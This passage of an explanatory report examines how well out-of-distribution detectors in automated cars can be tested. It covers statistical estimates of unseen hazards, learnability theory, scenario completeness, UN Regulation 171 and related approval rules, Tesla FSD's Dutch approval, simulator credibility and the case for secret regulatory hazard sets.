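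A team that checks the estimate every week and stops testing when it looks low enough tends to stop in a week when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues also developed an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the team stops. On records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound, even one valid for only one check. The basic method still requires independent samples from the conditions in which the system will operate, but an extension allows testers to sample tasks differently.

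Software testers have used similar estimates for years. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next test input will reveal a new one. Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post from an automated-driving testing company, concludes that this method falls far short for cars. The risk from an undiscovered fault depends on how often it would arise on the road and how much harm it would do. The estimate covers neither, so a fault that makes a car double-park counts as much as one that kills someone. Engineers also change the software and the tests between rounds, so results from different rounds don't form one sample.

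A fleet log would show roughly how often cars meet each class of hazard, but not how much harm each class causes. The 15% of hazards from unseen classes could cause 2% of the harm or 60% of it.

### Why no gate can catch everything

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in general, no method can learn from normal data alone to detect every kind of novelty it might encounter. The paper is a longer version of their 2022 conference paper.

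They describe each possible situation as a domain D, which is a mixture of normal and novel inputs. A learning algorithm A receives n normal examples S and produces a detector with an average loss, or risk, of R_D. OOD detection is **learnable** if, for every domain under consideration,

E[R_D(A(S)) − lowest possible R_D] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The lowest possible risk is that of the best detector the method could have produced. With enough normal data, a successful method would therefore get close to the best detector for any domain, without having trained on the novel inputs.

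The simplest obstacle is that a hazard can look like something harmless. At night, a strip of tar on the road and a thin hose may produce almost the same camera image. The best detector would ignore such images in a city with many tar strips and few hoses, but flag them on a street where firefighters are working. Training data from normal driving contain tar strips but no hoses, so they could be identical for both places. The algorithm would then produce the same detector for both, however much normal data it had, and that detector would be wrong for at least one of them.

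Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also fail when normal and novel inputs never overlap. A detector can draw only certain kinds of boundary around the normal data, and where that boundary should go may depend on where the novel inputs lie. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but so many that the guarantee is probably of little practical use.

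Other, more encouraging results show that detection is learnable when novel images clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style. A cartoon among street photographs would meet this condition, but a hose on wet asphalt might not. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors. Tests by Keser and colleagues fit this conclusion, since one detector did very well on heavy fog but hardly better than chance on inserted objects.

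Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this standard allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every case. But if the amount needed depends on the hazard, the developers of a gate can't tell whether they have enough data for a hazard they have never seen.

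None of these theorems gives a detection rate for a particular gate. A gate could catch every hazard in a city for ten years without contradicting the theorems. But normal driving data alone can't guarantee that, so developers also need assumptions about what the hazards will be like and evidence that those assumptions hold.

### Fewer hazards, or fairer tests

Restricting where the car drives can make such assumptions more plausible. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first Level 3 system, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Motorways have no intersections or parked cars, and pedestrians are rare, so many of the social hazards in SENSE-VAD could hardly occur. But cargo can still fall off a truck, or a fire crew run a hose across the motorway after a crash.

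Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, also recommend restricting the design domain, but say that developers can never completely disregard unknown unknowns in open traffic. They are sceptical of methods that try to cope with unknown unknowns while the car is driving, because a system can contain only limited knowledge. They consider it more effective to observe cars in use and update them. This is a serious objection to relying on gates, because the developers of a novelty score choose which features it compares, and a hazard that looks normal in those features will get a low score.

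Testers can also hold out whole classes, as Adejumo and colleagues did for their fine-tuned model. The testers set some classes aside before development starts, build the gate and fix its threshold without them, and then test the gate on them once. If the testers adjust the gate after seeing the results, those classes are no longer held out.

The number of held-out classes limits what such a test can prove. Even if testers drew 15 classes at random and the gate caught a random variant of every one, they could be 95% confident only that its detection rate was above 82%. SENSE-VAD has three classes that appear only in its test set, and with three the bound would fall to 37%. Held-out classes also usually come from the same list as the training classes, so they may resemble those classes more than new hazards on the road will.

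Hazards written by an independent team reduce this problem, because the team doesn't know what the gate's developers had in mind. Some benchmarks already partly separate the two groups. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) notes that SegmentMeIfYouCan, the collection of real road-obstacle photographs, requires developers to submit their results. This makes it harder to tune a detector to the test, but developers still know what kinds of obstacle to expect.

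Comparing lists from two independent teams would also give an estimate of how many hazards both overlooked, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each team lists 50 classes of hazard, and 20 classes appear on both lists. The second team thought of 40% of the first team's hazards, so it may have thought of about 40% of all hazards. That implies a total of 50 / 0.4 = 125. The two lists together contain 80, which leaves about 45 that neither team thought of. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things. The method also can't count hazards that neither team could have imagined.

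### Has the fleet recorded every kind of scenario?

Driving researchers have developed ways to measure whether a collection of recorded scenarios is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this question as a coupon collector's problem, like filling an album with football stickers. They assume that one type of scenario is missing from the collection, choose how often it occurs, and simulate how many recordings a team would need to see every type at least once.

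For a missing type that makes up 0.1% of scenarios, three of their four examples needed about 3,000 recordings for 95% confidence. The fourth needed 46,000 because it also contained known types as rare as 0.01%. For a missing type that makes up 0.001% of scenarios, the first example needed about 330,000 recordings.

This method tests for one missing type at a time, so it can overlook many rarer ones. Suppose 1,000 other types each make up 0.01% of scenarios, or 10% in total. After 3,000 recordings, about 740 of them would still be unseen, together making up 7.4% of future scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate would detect this unseen share, because about 222 types would have appeared exactly once, and 222 / 3,000 is also 7.4%.

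*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the coupon-collector method to recordings of German motorway traffic. A neural network sorts the scenarios into categories, so experts don't have to define each category. The paper also examines how the number of categories affects the amount of data needed.

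Their approach suits lane changes better than strange objects. The network assigns every scenario to the closest existing category, so it could mistake an unfamiliar scenario for a familiar one. Its input describes only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a hose would affect the data only if drivers braked or swerved to avoid it.

JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a report by a German reliability consultancy, instead uses the rate at which new scenarios turn up during a measurement campaign. It fits a model from reliability engineering, known as Crow-AMSAA, in which the number of types found by time t is

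N(t) = λ · t^β

If β is less than 1, new types become rarer as the campaign continues. Suppose a fleet finds 100 types in 1,000 hours, and β is 0.5. The current rate is then β · N(t) / t, or one new type every 20 hours. After 4,000 hours, the fleet would have found 200 types, and the rate would only have halved, to one new type every 40 hours.

These figures differ from coverage, which measures how well a scenario database represents the driving data a team has already collected. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the extreme example of a database with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, which can achieve 100% coverage by one measure. Completeness is whether the data contain everything relevant in the design domain, and the paper leaves measures of it to future research. Roßberg and colleagues make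 the related criticism that methods using a fixed set of tags to describe scenarios can't detect a scenario for which there is no tag.

Even a reliable estimate might be unfavorable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers the case where dangerous conditions have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of conditions, each very rare. Finding enough of these conditions before release may then cost too much, even if a car handles every known hazard well.

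## What could such results establish for regulatory approval?

Simulation results can prove to an approval authority that a gate misses a particular hazard. Backed by track tests, they can also help show that a gate catches listed hazards at a stated rate. They can't establish on their own that a gate will catch hazards nobody listed, or that the car is safe enough to sell. The authority's rules determine how it can use such results, and these rules differ between driver assistance and automated driving.

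### Which rules apply?

In the European Union, Japan and many other markets, a manufacturer needs **type approval**, an authority's check of a type of vehicle or system before it goes on sale. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement share many technical rules and recognize each other's approvals. For driver assistance, the main rule is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which took effect on 22 September 2024. The requirements given below are the original ones, some of which UNECE has since amended.

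UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026. Both cover automated driving, not driver assistance. CTV News reports that they have identical contents but belong to two international agreements with partly different members.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force and should take effect around the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted six months after that date unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object. A UNECE official quoted by CTV News also expected the new rules to take effect in January 2027, although UN News (2026) expected this in about a month. By contrast, the vote itself establishes a global technical regulation, but each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for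 Comment* (2026).

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after sale, through enforcement and defect investigations. A company could therefore rely partly on a simulated detection rate that no authority has checked when deciding whether to sell a system. Consumer Reports (2026) warns that if NHTSA adopts the UN approach without independent review, manufacturers' safety arguments could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

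China's representative told a UNECE meeting in January that the country's automated driving regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

### Warnings under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 does not require an OOD gate. Its closest equivalent is a set of rules about **system boundaries**, the measurable limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to help the driver. These include limits of the design domain, such as road type or weather.

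The system must "aim to detect" these boundaries. If it identifies that it has crossed one, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and notify the driver immediately. If it identifies that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". The regulation doesn't specify this lead time in seconds or set a minimum detection rate. Warnings must be timely and unambiguous and can be visual, audible or felt, so the general rule doesn't exclude a silent one.

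The words "aim to" weaken the requirement considerably. Under the regulation, any failure in the assessment to meet a "shall" requirement counts as non-compliance. A system that "shall aim to" do something may sometimes fail, provided the manufacturer can explain why and show that the system is still free from unreasonable risk.

The manufacturer also declares the boundaries. UNECE lists conditions to consider, including fog, road works and accidents, but only as guidance. If the system can't detect a declared boundary, the manufacturer must justify to the authority why this is safe. A fire hose comes under these rules only if the manufacturer has declared hoses, or something broader such as emergency scenes, as a boundary. The manufacturer can't declare a hazard that nobody has thought of. It must separately analyse how a system with no faults could create danger by misinterpreting its surroundings,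 but this analysis also depends on what the manufacturer's engineers can imagine.

### How much testing does approval involve?

The track tests in Regulation 171 use cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and bicycles, or dummies that resemble them. The authority chooses the speeds, angles and positions, and may add tests. It must also check some situations near the system's limits, and the regulation gives an "object difficult to detect" as an example. The authority could therefore already test a system with a hose on the track.

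A system counts as having a declared capability, such as braking for a stationary car, if it succeeds in at least 90% of the relevant tests. Nine successes in ten tests would meet this standard but would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 61%.

The authority's own check is smaller. It runs each basic test twice, and a third time if one run fails, and the system needs two successes. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

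p² · (3 − 2p)

A system that works 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, but one that works only 70% of the time still has a 78% chance. The authority can ask for more runs, but approval also relies on the manufacturer's evidence.

That evidence can, but need not, include simulation. Each requirement needs at least one assessment on a track or public road, but the authority can let the manufacturer cover variations by other means, including virtual tests. The regulation gives reaching a different boundary as an example of a variation. A manufacturer might therefore test its warning system physically in heavy rain and cover glare and fog only in simulation.

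After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any collision it learns of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed, if the system was on or had been on within the previous five seconds. At least once a year, it must also report the distance driven and how often the system deactivated itself because it had crossed a boundary. The authority can use these figures to calculate how often the system deactivates itself per kilometre, but not its detection rate, because nobody reports the boundaries that the system failed to notice.

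### How does a simulator earn credibility?

A manufacturer that uses virtual tests under Regulation 171 must submit a credibility assessment of its simulator. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether the people using it have the right training, and whether it suits the purpose. Most of the detailed guidance on the assessment is recommended rather than required.

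The manufacturer first states the simulator's purpose and limits. Engineers check the code and vary the inputs to find which affect the results most. They then compare simulated and physical tests on chosen measures, such as the car's position, speed and the moment it brakes. UNECE also lists "detection rate" as a possible measure, so a team could compare a gate's simulated and physical detection rates. Finally, they estimate how uncertain the results are and add a safety margin. For example, if a simulator might overstate a gate's detection rate by six percentage points, a simulated rate of 95% would support a claim of only 89%.

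The authority may audit the documents and test the simulator. If virtual and physical results differ too much, it can ask for either test to be repeated.

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, an international specification, deals with the same problem. It covers the qualification of a virtual test environment's performance, development process, and use. Use matters because a good simulator can produce unreliable evidence if, for example, a team built it for lane changes and then runs fire scenes in it.

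The rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed wording for Regulation 185 that would let an authority run its own confirmatory tests virtually. These tests should stay within what the simulator can do. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a June proposal for the global regulation that would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations. UNECE groups are also discussing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the issues they have yet to settle include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

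### Does validation on ordinary traffic cover strange hazards?

Showing that a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic well only partly validates it for unfamiliar hazards. A good braking model remains valid, because a car's brakes work the same way whether it stops for a van or a hose. But the camera model may never have had to reproduce wet canvas under flashing lights, or the lidar model a spray of water.

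A gate is also sensitive to details that hardly affect driving. Suppose its alarm threshold is 0.065, and a hose scores 0.070 in the simulator but 0.060 on the road. The gate flags the simulated hose and misses the real one, even though a difference of 0.010 may look small in a validation report. Background details can matter too, as the small-car experiment showed when none of the failures appeared in a simulated copy of an unfamiliar room.

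UNECE's guidance recommends choosing enough validation scenarios to give confidence that the simulator will "perform in the same manner" in scenarios left out of the validation. For ordinary traffic, engineers can estimate its accuracy between the speeds and distances they tested. It is much less clear how tests with cars and pedestrians could support a prediction of its accuracy for an unfamiliar object such as a hose.

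Regulation 171 has a stricter rule for simulations used to verify a manufacturer's safety concept. The manufacturer must show that the simulator is valid "for the scenario concerned", including how its results correlate with physical tests. The regulation also recommends simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test physically, where this correlation is hardest to show.

A partial solution is to stage some strange hazards on a track. Engineers could set aside a few, such as a hose, a mattress and a sheet of plastic, predict the gate's score for each one in the simulator, and then measure it on the track. They should compare the scores as well as the alarms, and include ordinary objects as controls. If the predictions hold for objects that the developers didn't tune the simulator for, there is some reason to trust it on similar objects, but much less reason to trust it on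 a sinkhole or a crowd running from a fire.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD. The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. Article 39 allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows at least an equivalent level of safety. Such an approval applies provisionally in the country that grants it until the EU decides. RDW notes that Ford used Article 39 for its hands-free motorway system.

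RDW also stresses that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. The crashes NHTSA is investigating are therefore limited evidence about the European version, and so would be a detection rate measured in simulation on the American one.

Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme included more than 1.6 million km on EU roads, over 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track test scenarios. Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements. The authority, RDW, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, that it also collected and assessed its own data.

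Alvarez (2026) reports in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* that RDW's data experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis, comparing test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it. RDW also reported 24 million km without a relevant incident. If incidents are independent, this supports a rate below one in 8 million km with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence against frequent incidents, but fatal crashes are much rarer than one in 8 million km even with human drivers. The figure also covers the car and its supervising driver together, so it doesn't measure how often the system would have failed alone.

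The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* reports that a Reuters investigation questioned the public evidence. Tesla's "evidence dashboard" compares FSD cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD sample covers at most hundreds of thousands of miles, while the owners' cars cover hundreds of millions. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this makes it impossible to compare crash rates. Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking and horn use, some of which researchers considered poor indicators of crash danger.

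Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla urged RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work. RDW responded by proposing a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently".

Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that the full safety file is not public and that Tesla asked for it to stay sealed. Regulation 171 lets manufacturers keep their detailed hazard analysis on their own premises, as long as the authority can inspect it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check which boundaries Tesla declared or how well the system detects them. None of the published figures seems to be a detection rate for unfamiliar hazards, simulated or real.

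The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked RDW which amendments to Regulation 171 it applied and whether the regulation's reporting duties apply to FSD. It also asked how RDW verified that the system is equally safe in other EU countries.

Nordic officials had more specific doubts. In an email quoted in Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, a Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really presenting a system for hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. The article also mentions questions about how FSD would handle elk. A Danish official, however, was impressed by how it coped with rush-hour traffic in Copenhagen. Simulating elk on icy roads would be an inexpensive way to look for failures, but the value of a good result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces elk and ice.

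By early December, the EU had not decided whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that at least seven countries had granted national approvals and that Germany's transport minister had backed approval across the EU. EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the vote could take place on 15 December.

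### Claim 1: the gate misses a particular hazard

The easiest claim to prove with a simulation is that a gate fails. If the gate repeatedly misses a hose across a wet street at night, the result disproves any claim that it always detects hoses, at least in that simulator. This conclusion doesn't depend on how common hoses are or how well the gate handles other hazards.

Testers still have to rule out a fault in the simulation. The simulated hose might be too dark, or so flat that even a person would miss it. Comparing the scene with photographs would help, and restaging it on a track would be better.

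A confirmed miss wouldn't automatically block approval under Regulation 171. If the manufacturer had declared hoses as a boundary, the system would only have to aim to detect them, so the manufacturer could still argue that the risk was acceptable. But the authority could ask the manufacturer to explain that specific failure.

### Claim 2: an update made the gate no worse

Manufacturers update their software often, and Regulation 171 requires them to notify the authority of changes to the approved type. The authority can extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. In November, RDW approved changes to FSD that reduced its maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

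Simulation is well suited to checking updates because testers can run the old and new versions on exactly the same hazards. If b is the number of hazards that only the new version catches, c the number that only the old one catches, and n the total, then

change in detection rate = (b − c) / n

with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n when b and c are similar.

Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 hazards and the new one catches 905 of the same 1,000, with 35 newly caught and 30 newly missed. The detection rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +2.1. If testers had used a different set of 1,000 hazards for each version, the interval would run from −2.1 to +3.1. An authority that tolerates a drop of up to two points could accept the first result but not the second.

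Both intervals would be wider if the 1,000 cases were variants of a few classes. The overall rate can hide a serious change. If all 30 newly missed cases are hoses, the update may have made the car much worse near fire crews. Testers also need to compare the two versions' false alarms.

Testing both versions in the same simulator cancels many of the simulator's errors, but not all. If the developers trained the new version on images from that simulator, it may perform better in the simulator without performing better on the road. A smaller set of real recordings would help reveal this.

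### Claim 3: the gate catches listed hazards at a stated rate

In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of US adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. Requiring a stated detection rate for listed hazards would be similar. A usable claim might be that the gate catches 95% of hoses, mattresses and fallen cyclists at least 70 metres away, with no more than one false alarm in 100 hours. The manufacturer would also have to explain how it chose the variants and confirm that it fixed the threshold beforehand.

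The simulation shows how often the gate catches simulated versions of those hazards. To connect this with physical hazards, testers can restage a random sample. Suppose the gate catches 95% of simulated hazards, and testers stage 29 of the caught ones on a track. If it catches all 29 again, they can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the hazards caught in simulation would also be caught on the track. The overall rate on the track would then be at least

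0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%

even if the gate missed every hazard that it had missed in simulation. With 59 successes instead of 29, the bound rises to about 90%. Supporting a rate of 95% this way would require a simulated rate above 95% and many more track tests.

This calculation treats the simulated rate as exact and the track tests as independent, so staging the same hose 29 times would not be enough. Because a track is tidier than most streets, some of the checks should use real recordings. The false-alarm rate should come from ordinary driving on public roads.

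### Claim 4: the gate also catches unlisted hazards

Simulating more variants of listed hazards can't establish this claim. Tests on held-out classes would give the best support simulation can offer, but the results would still apply only to hazards the simulator can show.

An authority would also need evidence from outside the simulator. A manufacturer could log the hazards its fleet meets after release, including those that drivers handled without a crash, and record how many belong to new classes. The reports that Regulation 171 requires would miss most of these events, because its immediate notices cover only the more serious collisions. But the authority and the manufacturer can agree to add information to the yearly report, and it would be useful to include a sample of newly discovered hazards.

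Until such evidence exists, a manufacturer could make a narrower claim by restricting where the system can be used. An authority could also approve the car on the assumption that the gate will miss some unlisted hazards, if the manufacturer can show that the driver or another safety system would usually handle them.

### Claim 5: the car is acceptably safe

Under Regulation 171, a system poses an unreasonable risk if it raises the overall risk compared with manual driving in similar situations within its boundaries. According to Connected Automated Driving, the new rules for automated driving require systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports supports this standard in principle but says regulators need objective criteria for measuring it.

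A detection rate covers only one step between a hazard and a safe outcome. Suppose a gate flags 95% of hazards, 80% of those alerts come early enough, and drivers respond correctly to 90% of the timely alerts. The combination works for

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68%

of hazards. Improving the gate to 99% raises this only to 71%, while making 95% of the alerts timely would raise it to 81%. A simulator may help measure when alerts sound, but real drivers have to supply the last number. Regulation 171's introduction warns that a better system can make drivers trust it more and supervise it less, so the last number could fall as the system improves.

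Most crashes also involve nothing unfamiliar. A car with a perfect gate for hoses could still follow other cars too closely. An authority therefore has to weigh the gate's results alongside evidence about normal driving, false alarms, driver monitoring and crashes after release.

The new rules for automated driving make these kinds of evidence part of a **safety case**, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the global regulation uses this approach instead of a single performance measure. A detection rate from simulation could support one part of the argument, but even a rate of 99% would not make up for weaknesses in the rest.

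### Should authorities keep a secret set of hazards?

If manufacturers know which hazards an authority will use, they can train their gates on those hazards. A good result would then be weak evidence of how the gates handle other hazards. An authority could avoid this by keeping a private bank of hazards, drawing a random selection for each approval, and using it to test software that the manufacturer can no longer change. This would give much better evidence for claim 4 than a public list.

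The idea has some precedent. Under Regulation 171, the authority already chooses the route for public-road tests and can add track tests. The European Commission's proposal for Regulation 185 would also allow confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the design domain. These powers let an authority choose its own scenarios, but they don't require it to keep any secret or to include unfamiliar hazards.

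Like any test with injected hazards, a hidden set would need ordinary objects as controls and many classes of hazard.

Leakage is the most obvious difficulty. A car's software receives images of each hazard during the test, so a manufacturer that can read the logs afterwards can add the hazard to its training data. An authority could run the test on its own computers and report only a pass or a fail. But a manufacturer whose software fails will reasonably want to see the evidence, especially if it suspects a fault in the simulation, so the authority may have to reveal some hazards after each test and replace them.

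A manufacturer that can retake the test may pass by chance, even if the test hazards haven't leaked. Suppose an authority draws 20 hazard classes at random and requires a gate to catch 18. A gate with a true detection rate of 80% has a 21% chance of passing. If the manufacturer submits five equally good versions, each tested on a new draw, the chance that at least one passes is 68%. Reusing the same 20 classes would instead let the manufacturer learn from the results. Authorities would have to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

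Cost could be a greater obstacle in practice. Manufacturers use different cameras, sensors and software, so one set of simulated images won't work for every car. The authority could build sensor models for each car, which would be expensive, or run its hazards in the manufacturer's simulator, which would make it harder to keep them secret. That simulator might also have no model of a particular hazard, such as a hose, and under the Commission's proposal, virtual tests should stay within the simulator's capabilities. Several authorities could split the cost of a shared bank of hazards, but a single leak would then affect all of them.

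The set would also lose value as it ages. Hazards that are unfamiliar today may be common in training data in two years, partly because companies collect more fleet data and partly because news reports make certain failures famous. Replacing old hazards solves this but makes results from different years hard to compare. An authority could keep some hazards from one year to the next to check whether the new selection is easier or harder, but this would expose those hazards in more tests.

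Under Regulation 171, the criteria for passing a test come only from the regulation's technical requirements and the manufacturer's declarations. If a system misses a hidden hazard that neither covers, the authority may ask questions, but it isn't clear that the miss could justify refusing approval. To give results on a hidden set of hazards more legal weight, regulators would have to add a requirement on unfamiliar hazards, with a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.

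Keeping the hazards secret would also make it harder for the public to judge the authority's work. If the authority published retired hazards along with each system's results, outside researchers could check whether the tests were realistic and fairly applied.
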